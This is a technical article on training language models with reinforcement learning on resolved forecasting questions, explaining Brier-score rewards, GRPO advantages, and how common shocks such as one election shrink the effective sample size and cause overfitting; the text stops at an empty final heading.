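# Why reinforcement learning on forecasting questions overfits to a few common shocks

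## How does a language model learn from forecasting questions?

A forecasting question asks about a future event and states the rules for deciding the answer and the date by which it will be known. Polymarket, where users bet real money on such questions, and Metaculus, where they do not, host thousands of them. Researchers first put these questions to large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how well the models predict, and more recently to train them. In training, the model gives a probability that the event will happen, and a formula calculates a reward based on how close that probability was to the actual outcome. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, then adjusts the model. However, thousands of questions from the same months may depend on a few events, and a model may score well on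 past events because it has already picked up how they ended.

AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, although the human forecasts date from 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. Training on forecasts may have contributed little to the earlier part of this improvement. The forecasting company Mantic wrote in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that the most successful approach in tournaments had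 been an off-the-shelf model plus software that gathers relevant news for it.

### One question from start to finish

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a Polymarket question about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. Suppose a model has a knowledge cutoff of 30 November 2023, meaning that its training data are said to contain nothing later, and the market opened in the first days of December. The researcher picks an as-of date, the date up to which the forecaster may use information, between the market's opening and its scheduled close. In this example, it is 12 December 2023. A search tool collects news from before that day, and the researcher puts the headlines or a summary into the prompt with the question and its rules. The model writes out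 some reasoning and ends with a probability, such as 0.7.

On 14 March 2024 the question resolves, meaning its outcome is settled. The answer is yes, which counts as 1. The reward depends only on the forecast, 0.7, and the outcome, 1, so a lucky 0.7 reached through foolish reasoning earns as much as a careful one.

A recent survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), writes the model's task as reporting P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is the outcome and I is the information available strictly before the decision. In some systems, the model also gathers I itself. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search a dated news archive and return to the same question on several dates before the question resolves. The model's losses can then come from evidence it failed to find or from a probability that does not fit the evidence it found.

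### Why a squared error

The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y. If the event happens (y = 1), a forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and a reward of −0.09. Lower Brier scores are better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is a convenient baseline for a forecaster with no information.

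The square matters. Suppose that the event has a true probability q of 0.7 and that the penalty is the plain distance between p and y. Reporting 0.7 then costs 0.42 on average and reporting 1.0 only 0.30, so a model would learn to exaggerate. With the Brier score the expected penalty is

E[(p − y)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p = q. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Some training runs instead use the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is also strictly proper but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

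A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score on average over the possible outcomes, but each question has only one outcome. When the true probability q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.95 has a worse expected score of 0.2725. But the 0.95 forecast scores better whenever the answer is yes, which happens 70% of the time. Honest forecasts reliably score better only over many questions, and only if the outcomes of those questions are not strongly correlated.

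### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may lead to 0.9 on one attempt and to 0.6 on the next. Each sampled answer, with its reasoning, is a rollout. Policy-gradient methods make use of the spread between rollouts. They raise the probability of answers that earned more than expected and lower the probability of those that earned less, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, explain. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind much recent training of reasoning models, estimates "expected" by sampling several rollouts for the same question and taking their mean reward. In the simplest version, rollout i has the advantage

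Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G),

and the training step shifts the model's parameters in the direction Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ), where π(oᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to writing rollout oᵢ. A positive advantage makes the whole rollout likelier, reasoning included, and a negative one makes it less likely.

For example, four rollouts on the SpaceX question might end in 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The answer was yes, so the rewards would average −0.225. The table shows each rollout's advantage for that answer, its advantage if the answer had been no, and the average of the two for an event with a true probability of 70%.

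| Forecast | Reward if yes | Advantage if yes | Reward if no | Advantage if no | Average advantage at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.215 | −0.81 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.135 | −0.49 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.065 | −0.36 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.415 | −0.04 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

The training step uses only the columns for yes, where the 0.9 rollout is reinforced most strongly. The 0.7 rollout ranks first only in the last column, which is an average that no single question can provide. The model approaches that average by training on many comparable questions, some of which resolve yes and others no. A common shock, one event that moves many outcomes at once, removes some of this evidence. Sampling forty rollouts instead of four would not replace it, because all forty would be scored against the same outcome.

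The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts the target for forecasts. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, the division changes the target for each outcome from its true probability to that probability divided by the standard deviation of rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the total is 1. With the four forecasts above, the standard deviation is 0.245 for yes and 0.276 for no, which moves the target from 0.70 to 0.72. The error grows when the forecasts cluster closely around 0.7. The ratio of the yes and no standard deviations is then about 3 to 7, which puts the target near 0.84, above the forecasts.

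Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories with known probabilities. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards, drove the forecast in each category to the lowest or highest available value. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 without the division. A real language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, with a calibration error of 0.29 with the division and at most 0.04 without it. Recent forecasting runs mostly leave the division out.

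### Why the questions come from the recent past

Reinforcement learning has done best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer at once. Most subjects have no such checker. Human raters are slow and can be wrong, and a second language model judging from the same material only adds another opinion. Forecasts can be checked against what later happens. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor that sees news up to the as-of date and a separate, frozen model that reads later sources to establish what happened. The second model never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise without favouring the predictor. Training on outcomes also leaves room for a model to forecast better than people do. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained only to match market prices would have difficulty beating those prices.

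A model can train on live questions, but the reward arrives only when a question resolves, which takes six months for a question that runs that long. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model trained on live questions for eight consecutive days, and its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose.

Most researchers therefore use events that have already happened, but after the model's training data ends. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that a model's parameters stay fixed once its training ends, so it has not learned about later events. The model with the November 2023 cutoff can still be asked to forecast the flight of March 2024, provided that nothing in the prompt reveals the result. This way, researchers can train a model on months of resolved questions in a few days. Events from before the cutoff are much less useful.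 Lee and colleagues argue that a model that remembers the result doesn't need to search or reason, so the reward strengthens recall.

This leaves the period from the cutoff to the present, minus whatever the researchers hold out for testing. Ye and colleagues started from a model released on 28 July 2025, trained it on 1,028 events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on the next three months. *Future-as-Label* also had seven months, from July 2024 to January 2025, and 5,120 questions. Chandak and colleagues got about 52,000 questions by having a language model write them from news articles. Those questions resolved over about sixteen months, up to April 2025. The start of their period is partly a guess, because the makers of their base model publish no cutoff and the model gave inconsistent dates when asked. Stated cutoffs are not fully reliable either.

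An older model would have a longer window, but Lee and colleagues point out that older models are weaker and lack the recent background that many questions require. The window shrinks to almost nothing with each new model. Lee and colleagues also warn that a short window reflects the biases of its period, so a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a downturn.

### One training run in detail

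Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe one of the early runs with this design in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, small for the time, and 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they drew a random as-of date between its opening and scheduled close and retrieved headlines from before that date. A second set of experiments added 100,000 questions generated by a language model, largely from news. The reward was the negative Brier score, with −1 for any answer that contained no usable probability.

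The model saw each question once, in chronological order. Turtel and colleagues ruled out a second pass because, they write, repeated exposure leads to severe overfitting, in which the model in effect learns the future. They report no measurement of this, but a model that can memorise outcomes on a second pass presumably learns something about them on the first.

The researchers compared several algorithms. When they trained the model with standard GRPO, using four rollouts per question and the division by the standard deviation, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. The researchers added penalties for both problems and for answers that lacked an explanation. Their best results came from ReMax, which subtracts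 a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group's mean.

The test set held 1,265 Polymarket questions, each with an as-of date later than the last resolution in the training data. Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose scheduled close had already passed, because questions that resolve early tend to be ones where something happened. They also dropped questions that another model, OpenAI's o3, flagged for having headlines with information from after the as-of date. They did not apply these extra checks to the training questions.

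| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, ensemble of seven | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price at the as-of date | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the base model and the market. The best version, which scored 0.190 by combining seven forecasts per question, also beat o1 by 0.011. At the time, o1 was a leading model, and it was probably ten to a hundred times larger. The margin is barely significant, and averaging may account for part of it. The run without the division scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1. The extra 100,000 questions improved the score little. ReMax had already reached 0.199 with the first 10,000, and part of the improvement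 to 0.190 came from the ensemble.

In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues also let the model bet one share on every test question against the market price. It made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Nearly all of the model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The forecasts therefore seem to contain information that the prices lacked, even though the prices were more accurate overall.

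The Brier score of 0.190 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.178 to 0.203. Such an interval normally treats the 1,265 questions as independent. The three published example questions all concern dates in the second half of the same February, though their subjects look unrelated: a new iPhone, the temperature in London and a Southampton football match.

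## How much independent evidence do thousands of related questions contain?

If the 1,265 scores are correlated, the true interval around 0.190 is wider than the published one. The same problem arises in surveys. Twenty people from one village tend to resemble each other, so interviewing them reveals less about a country than interviewing twenty people from twenty villages. The effective sample size of a set of correlated questions is the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise estimate.

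### Deriving the effective sample size

Take n yes-or-no questions whose outcomes each have variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between pairs of outcomes. A researcher wants to estimate how often such questions resolve yes and uses the average outcome. The variance of that average combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances, because each pair counts twice:

Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n²

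= (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With m independent questions the variance would be σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

and this m is the effective sample size. It equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. For any positive r it climbs towards 1/r as n grows and never passes it. An average correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any single pair of questions, yet it means that even a million of them are worth no more than 100 independent ones.

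The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived it from a statistical model and concluded that it is conservative, meaning it tends to overstate the loss. But the formula can understate the loss if the clusters differ in size and the researcher uses the average size. Lynn and Gabler (2005), in *Survey Methodology*, give the example of Norway's part of a European survey, where the average cluster held 18.7 people but the correct figure for the formula was 44.1, because most of the people interviewed were in large clusters.

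The same arithmetic applies to scores. Nobody has published the average correlation between the Brier scores on Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions. If it were 0.01, the questions would carry as much information as 93 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 0.14 to 0.24. That range includes both the untrained model's 0.215 and the market's 0.151. If the correlation were 0.001, the interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.21.

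### The hidden coin

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model in which r has an exact value. Before any question resolves, someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. Every question has a 2/3 chance of resolving yes if the coin landed heads and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Given the result of the flip, the questions resolve independently. A forecaster who cannot see the coin should give every question 50%, the average of 2/3 and 1/3. Paleka and colleagues use the model to study contests between forecasters, but it also shows how little independent evidence a large question set may contain.

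Each outcome has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two questions both resolve yes with probability

½ × (2/3)² + ½ × (1/3)² = 5/18.

If they were independent, the probability would be 1/4. The difference, 1/36, is their covariance, so

r = (1/36) / (1/4) = 1/9.

Ten questions therefore count as 5 independent ones, 100 count as 8.3, and 1,000 count as 8.9. The total never exceeds 9, however many questions are added. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 adds about as much evidence as 0.6 of an independent question.

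The limit is nine because, with enough questions, the share that resolve yes settles near either 1/3 or 2/3. Both are 1/6 away from the long-run average of 1/2, and 1/6 is also the standard deviation of the share of heads in nine fair coin flips.

Most real events influence a question less strongly than this coin. When the two hidden states are equally likely and the average chance of yes is 50%, r is the square of the difference between the chances of yes in the two states.

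| Chance of yes in the two states | Correlation r | Worth of 100 questions | Worth of 1,000 questions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 33% or 67% | 0.11 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.36 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

A weak shared influence removes a larger fraction of the evidence from a large question set than from a small one. If the gap is only ten percentage points, 100 questions contain about as much evidence as 50 independent ones, while 10,000 questions contain only about as much as 99.

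A researcher needs data from several flips to see the correlation. Within a single flip, the coin has moved all the questions by the same amount, so their outcomes show no correlation with one another. After heads, for example, the outcomes look exactly like independent draws, each with a two-thirds chance of yes.

This limits the usual remedy as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers who test language models on groups of related questions report clustered standard errors. The method starts from the ordinary standard error and adds the products of the deviations within each group:

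SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the overall average. If questions in a group tend to go well or badly together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The variance was thus about nine times the ordinary one, so the questions were worth about a ninth of their number. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in many languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

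Clustered standard errors need many independent clusters. If all the questions belong to one cluster, their deviations from the average sum to zero. The products of different questions' deviations then cancel almost all of the ordinary variance, and the formula returns a standard error close to zero. A researcher who treats a whole period as one cluster would therefore get a falsely precise result from the data that deserve the least confidence.

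### Ordinary noise and shock noise

The variance of the average also splits into two parts:

Var(average) = σ²(1 − r)/n + σ²r.

Only ordinary noise, the luck in how each question turns out, averages out as the number of questions n grows. Lee and colleagues list this noise and the scarcity of similar events among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

The other part, σ²r, is shock noise, which does not depend on n. In the hidden-coin model with 1,000 questions, ordinary noise contributes 0.0002 to the variance and shock noise contributes 0.028, so shock noise makes up over 99% of the total and can be reduced only by flipping the coin more times.

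Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, derive the same split for election forecasts. With T elections and n states in each, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(nT) + σ²ρ/T,

where ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's successes in different states in the same year. A US presidential election consists of 56 separate state and district contests. If ρ were 0.2, they would be worth 4.7 independent ones. The overall winner is a single outcome per election. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone guessing at random.

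The formula also shows that spreading questions over time increases the amount of independent evidence. A thousand questions from one flip of the hidden coin contain as much evidence as 8.9 independent questions. A thousand questions from ten flips, 100 from each, contain as much as 83, and a hundred questions from ten flips, ten from each, contain as much as 50.

The number of independent draws in a training set depends on both the period its questions cover and how long each shock lasts. Seven months may include about thirty separate spells of weather, but only one draw for questions about US government policy, because the administration stays the same throughout.

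### Where real questions share their causes

Paleka and colleagues use the 2024 US presidential election as a real example of one event that influences many questions. A forecaster asked in September 2024 whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025 should estimate the chance under each possible winner and average the two. But after the election, hundreds of questions about taxes, tariffs and foreign aid resolve under the same winner. If each policy typically had an 80% chance under one candidate and a 20% chance under the other, and all the policies leaned the same way, any number of these questions would contain no more evidence than three independent ones. In practice, some policies are more likely under one candidate and some under the other, so the correlations between outcomes have mixed signs and may average close to zero, even though the election still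 has a large effect on every outcome. Paleka and colleagues add that an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic probably affects almost every question of real-world importance.

Stock prices are easier to study because years of daily data exist. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that regularly gives new questions to models and people. At launch, its question bank contained 509 questions about share prices, each asking whether one company's closing price would be higher on a later date than on the day of the forecast. *Large-Scale Streaming Portfolio Optimization with Pauli Correlation Encoding* (2026), a paper on choosing stock portfolios, reports an average correlation of 0.278 between the daily returns of 300 large US companies.

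The questions ask only about direction, which loses some of the correlation. If returns follow a joint normal distribution with an average of zero, a correlation of ρ between two returns becomes

r = (2/π) arcsin ρ

between the two yes-or-no answers. A ρ of 0.278 gives an r of about 0.18, so 509 such questions with the same dates would be worth 5.5 independent ones, and no number would be worth more than 5.6. The paper also reports a lower average of 0.166 for 5,000 stocks over the turbulent years 2021 to 2024, which raises the limit to about nine. These are daily figures, and the correlation may differ over the longer spans that *ForecastBench* uses. The order of magnitude is still useful: hundreds of questions about share prices on one date contain perhaps five to ten questions' worth of evidence about how often such questions resolve yes.

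The rest of the question bank raises similar problems. Of its 6,435 questions, 4,375 came from datasets through fixed templates, which Paleka and colleagues list:

| Data source | Questions | Typical template |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED (political violence and protest) | 3,220 | Will a country have more events of one type in the next 30 days than its average over the past year? |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | Will this share close higher than on the forecast date? |
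| Wikipedia | 428 | Will this player's chess rating rise by at least 1%? Will this swimmer still hold the record? |
| FRED (US economic data service) | 166 | Will this interest rate or other financial series have risen? |
| DBnomics (economic and other statistics) | 52 | Will this French weather station be warmer than on the forecast date? |

A single warm front could determine the answers to most of the 52 temperature questions, while chess ratings and swimming records have little in common. The benchmark draws the same number of questions from each source, so ACLED questions don't dominate a test the way they do the full question bank.

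*ForecastBench* also asks each dataset question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. A share that has risen after a week is more likely to be above its starting price after a month. If prices follow a random walk without drift, the answers for neighbouring dates have correlations between about 0.3 and 0.6. Half of the questions in each 1,000-question set for language models are combination questions, which ask for the probability that two events both happen, or that one happens without the other. The question bank allows over six million pairs, and Karger and colleagues write that they effectively have access to millions of possible questions. Combination questions test whether a forecaster understands how events depend on each other, but they add no new outcomes, because their answers follow from how the 6,435 single questions resolved.

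Polymarket identifies some of this dependence by grouping related markets under a common event, such as one match or one election. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted 614,883 traded markets under 255,427 events. The typical event has one market, but sports events average five, and one has 144. Weighting events equally instead of markets can change the sign of a result. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every market counted equally but gained 4.1% when every event did. The two averages differ in what they measure as well as in precision, because events with many markets tended to have lower returns.

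Event labels miss causes that affect several events. Polymarket's cryptocurrency category has only 1.2 markets per event, which makes its 206,491 markets look nearly independent. Jerfy (2026), in *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting*, points out that regulatory news can move markets on both Bitcoin and Ethereum prices, and that interest rates affect both through investors' expectations. The number of forces driving such markets may be much smaller than the number of markets. Political crises can also link markets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of markets where insiders might trade, includes six markets on a crisis between the US and Iran and twelve on one between the US and Venezuela. In each group, one event drove several resolutions.

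Training sets that refresh daily face a short-term version of this problem. *FutureWorld* produces about 2,000 questions a day, all due to resolve the next day. It then keeps 500, balancing the subjects and reducing the number of similar questions within each. A sharp market fall the next day could still decide many of the remaining questions, even if their wording is quite different.

For most subjects nobody seems to have measured the correlation between forecasting questions, so the organisers of tournaments rely on judgement. In 2024, Metaculus discussed a group of questions on whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox. It argued that the group should count as more than one question but fewer than 15. For N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed each of several thresholds, it proposed that each should have a weight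 of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Under this rule, a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 15 counts as 3.75. An average correlation of 0.21 between the 15 questions would give the same effective sample size. With a fixed average correlation r, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, but under the rule it grows without limit as the group gets larger. About 60% of the questions in Metaculus's tournament received weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

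These weights account for links between questions that an organiser can recognise in advance. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* reports that the top bot in the following quarter's tournament had a weighted count of 237.6 on a set of 280 questions, so the weights reduced the count by at most 15%. That is a small correction for questions from a single quarter, although the organisers chose varied subjects.

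### When the average is the wrong quantity

The formula can mislead when outcomes are negatively correlated. For example, three markets might ask whether a football match will end in a home win, an away win or a draw. Exactly one resolves yes. If the three results are equally likely, r is −1/2, so the denominator 1 + (n − 1)r is zero and the effective sample size is infinite. This is correct but useless, because the rules of the questions fix the share of yes answers at one third. The three markets still describe only one match. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of training and test questions from Polymarket, likewise requires exactly one yes among the options of each multiple-choice event.

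Scores behave differently from outcomes. Suppose the true chances are 60% for the home side, 25% for a draw and 15% for the visitors, and a forecaster reports exactly these numbers. For a fixed forecast p, the Brier score is

(p − y)² = p² + (1 − 2p)y.

A yes outcome therefore lowers the score when p is above one half and raises it when p is below. The outcomes of the home and visitor questions have a correlation of −0.51. Since the two forecasts lie on opposite sides of one half, their scores have a correlation of +0.51. Both forecasts score well if the home team, the favourite, wins, and badly if the visitors win. The average score over all three questions is as precise as an average over 2.4 independent questions of the same kind.

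Scores on different questions can also be negatively correlated, which reduces the noise in the average score. In the hidden-coin model, a forecaster who gives every question 2/3 does well after heads and badly after tails, and the correlation between the scores is 1/9, the same as between the outcomes. Another forecaster might give 2/3 to a random half of the questions and 1/3 to the rest. The coin then raises the scores on one half by as much as it lowers them on the other, so the average score contains no shock noise, although the outcomes are as correlated as before.

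Comparisons between models have the same property. Miller recommends that researchers subtract the two models' scores question by question, which removes whatever makes a question easy or hard for both, along with any shock that moves both scores equally. But if one model assigns a probability of 2/3 to every hidden-coin question and the other assigns 1/2, the first model's lead depends entirely on the coin. Subtraction does not help in this case, because the differences still have a correlation of 1/9.

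For training, the correlation that matters is between the updates that different questions produce. Each update changes a model's parameters in many directions at once, and a shock may affect only some of those directions. We can add a visible clue to the hidden-coin model by giving half the questions strict rules, which lower the chance of yes by 20 percentage points, and half loose rules, which raise it by 20. After heads, 47% of the strict questions and 87% of the loose ones resolve yes. After tails, 13% of the strict questions and 53% of the loose ones do.

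The overall frequency is badly off whichever way the coin lands, but the gap between the groups is always 40 points. The coin shifts both groups equally, so the difference between them contains only ordinary noise. With 1,000 questions from one flip, a researcher can measure that gap with a standard error of about three points. A model can learn from the same data how much strict rules matter, even though the coin determines the updates that raise or lower all its forecasts together.

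The same questions may therefore provide as much evidence as about nine independent questions for one lesson and roughly a thousand for another. Reading a question's rules carefully and considering how much time remains before the deadline will probably help in any period. It is harder to predict whether a rule about markets or politics will continue to hold. "Announced tariffs usually take effect" might be right under one president and wrong under the next, and thousands of questions from a single term could not reveal this.

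## What does the model learn when one event decides many questions?

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 questions from the hidden-coin model, all from one period in which the coin fell heads. The model can't see the coin, and nothing in the wording tells one question from another, so it can only learn a single probability p to give every time. If a share s of the questions resolves yes, the average Brier score is

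(p − s)² + s(1 − s).

After heads, s is about 2/3. Training therefore moves the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3, and the score improves from 0.250 to 0.222.

The coin is flipped again for the next period. If it lands heads, a forecast of 2/3 scores 0.222 on the new questions too. If it lands tails, only a third of them resolve yes, and the score is (2/3 − 1/3)² + 2/9 = 0.333. The average is 0.278, worse than the 0.250 the untrained model gets in every period. Training therefore worsened the expected score on new questions by 1/36, the same amount by which it improved the score on the old ones.

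### More questions or more periods

With K periods of n questions each, the model learns the overall share of yes answers. Its expected score in a new period exceeds 0.250 by the variance of that share:

excess loss = 1/(36K) + 2/(9Kn).

The first term comes from the coin and the second from ordinary noise. Adding questions to each period shrinks only the second.

| Training questions | Periods | Expected Brier score in a new period |
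|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.278 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.278 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.253 |

A hundred questions from ten flips are better training data than a million from one.

The coin does less harm when it has less effect on the chance of yes. If it moves that chance by d in either direction, training on one period raises the expected Brier score in the next by d². When the chances are 45% or 55%, the increase is 0.0025, a tenth of the improvement that Turtel and colleagues' best version made on its test set, so real gains elsewhere could easily hide it. The increase is 0.09 for chances of 20% or 80%, more than the gap between their base model and the market.

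Real conditions also persist from one period to the next. If the coin has a 90% chance of keeping its side into the next period, the best forecast after heads is 0.63, and even the overfitted forecast of 2/3 beats 1/2 on average. The two forecasts do equally well when that chance is 75%. Some of what looks like overfitting is therefore useful knowledge of current conditions, and it makes forecasts worse only when those conditions change.

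A model that reads the news may know how the coin landed, just as it may know who won an election once it is over. It could then learn to forecast 2/3 after heads. But a training set drawn entirely from a heads period has no examples of what happens after tails, so the model would have to work that out from general knowledge or would wrongly apply what it learned from heads.

### Why subtracting the group's mean does not help

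GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the reward of each rollout, which removes some noise. It doesn't remove the coin, because every rollout in the group faces the same outcome. Averaged over a period's questions, a rollout with forecast pᵢ has the advantage

mean of (pⱼ − s)² over the group − (pᵢ − s)².

The term s(1 − s), which measures how hard the period's questions were, has cancelled. The share s has not, so the forecasts closest to it still earn the most. Suppose that each question gets three rollouts, with forecasts of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3:

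| Forecast | Average advantage after heads | Average advantage after tails | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.065 | +0.046 | −0.009 |
| 1/2 | +0.019 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| 2/3 | +0.046 | −0.065 | −0.009 |

The correct forecast of 1/2 has the highest advantage only in the last column, which requires both kinds of period. The learned baseline in ReMax has the same limitation. It can estimate how much reward to expect on a question, but subtracting the same number from every rollout doesn't change which rollout earned the most reward.

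Larger batches don't help either. In a batch of 256 questions from a heads period, about 171 push the forecast up and 85 push it down, and chance moves these counts by about eight. Doubling the batch makes the upward push more regular but no weaker. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training is a standard way to average out noisy updates, but here it makes the forecast settle more precisely on 2/3.

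This is compatible with Bereket and Leskovec's finding that GRPO without division by the standard deviation follows an unbiased gradient, up to a constant factor. Such a gradient is correct on average over repeated draws of the outcomes. In the hidden-coin model, each draw includes a new coin flip, but a training run on one period includes only one flip.

### Facts, base rates and judgement

Real questions have names, dates and subjects, so a model can learn much more from them than one probability. It can raise its training reward by memorising what happened, by learning how often certain kinds of events happened in that period and which way prices or policies moved, or by getting better at weighing evidence, which should help in any period.

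Before the current training runs began, people already worried that models would learn the outcomes of past events. In an exchange collected in *All of Lawrence Phillips's Comments + Replies*, the forecasting researcher Lawrence Phillips expected that simple training on past events would partly improve a model's judgement and partly go towards "knowing how the world played out" after its cutoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, agreed but was less troubled. He replied that it would still be important progress if the model also learned some general forecasting skill.

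Facts from one training question can reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but they argue that it teaches the model to forecast only over shorter horizons. The SpaceX question, for example, has an as-of date in December and resolves the following March. If the model trains on questions in order of resolution, its parameters may already reflect events from January and February when it reaches this one. The forecast is supposed to be three months ahead, but the model may know enough to make a much easier one.

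Some methods draw several training signals from a single event. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues score the model's forecasts for the same event on several dates against the same outcome. This can teach the model how to revise a forecast as news arrives. But the extra dates don't add any outcomes, and a model that has learned how an event ended can use that knowledge on every date.

A memorised result is of little use once new questions concern other events. Learned base rates can cause problems for longer. For example, a model trained during the economic boom that Lee and colleagues warn about might learn that most indicators rise, which would keep improving its forecasts until the downturn. Testing it on questions from the boom would not show whether it had learned good judgement or only this habit.

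Calibration training seems to help beyond the period its questions cover. Chandak and colleagues report that OpenForecaster, the 8-billion-parameter model they trained on their news questions, also became better calibrated on general tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. Learning which way the news went in 2024 can't explain that improvement.

When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, which ask for a name or a place, its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus didn't improve. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved forecasts on open-ended ones. Any general judgement gained from training didn't carry over well from one question format to the other.

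### Does a single pass prevent overfitting?

Turtel and colleagues trained their model in a single pass, which is a sensible protection against memorising outcomes because the model makes each forecast before the answer can affect its parameters. But a single pass doesn't stop the model from overfitting to an event that decides many questions, since each new question still depends on that same event.

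Suppose each outcome moves the forecast one hundredth of the way towards 0 or 1. Starting from 0.50 in a heads period, the forecast reaches about 0.61 after 100 questions and 0.67 after 500. The model never sees the same question twice, and its score on each new question, measured before it trains on that question, improves from 0.250 towards 0.222. A researcher watching this running score would see steady progress on unseen questions.

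The evidence that several passes over the training data cause severe overfitting is weaker than Turtel and colleagues' warning suggests. Chandak and colleagues' final run made five passes over its training questions, and the model still improved on later questions. Bereket and Leskovec's model made sixteen passes over the results of gene experiments and stayed well calibrated on genes it had not seen, as long as the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation. Gene experiments don't share an event such as an election or a market fall, so this result concerns only memorisation. Turtel and colleagues used a larger model and different questions, which may have been easier to memorise.

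### Another cause of extreme forecasts

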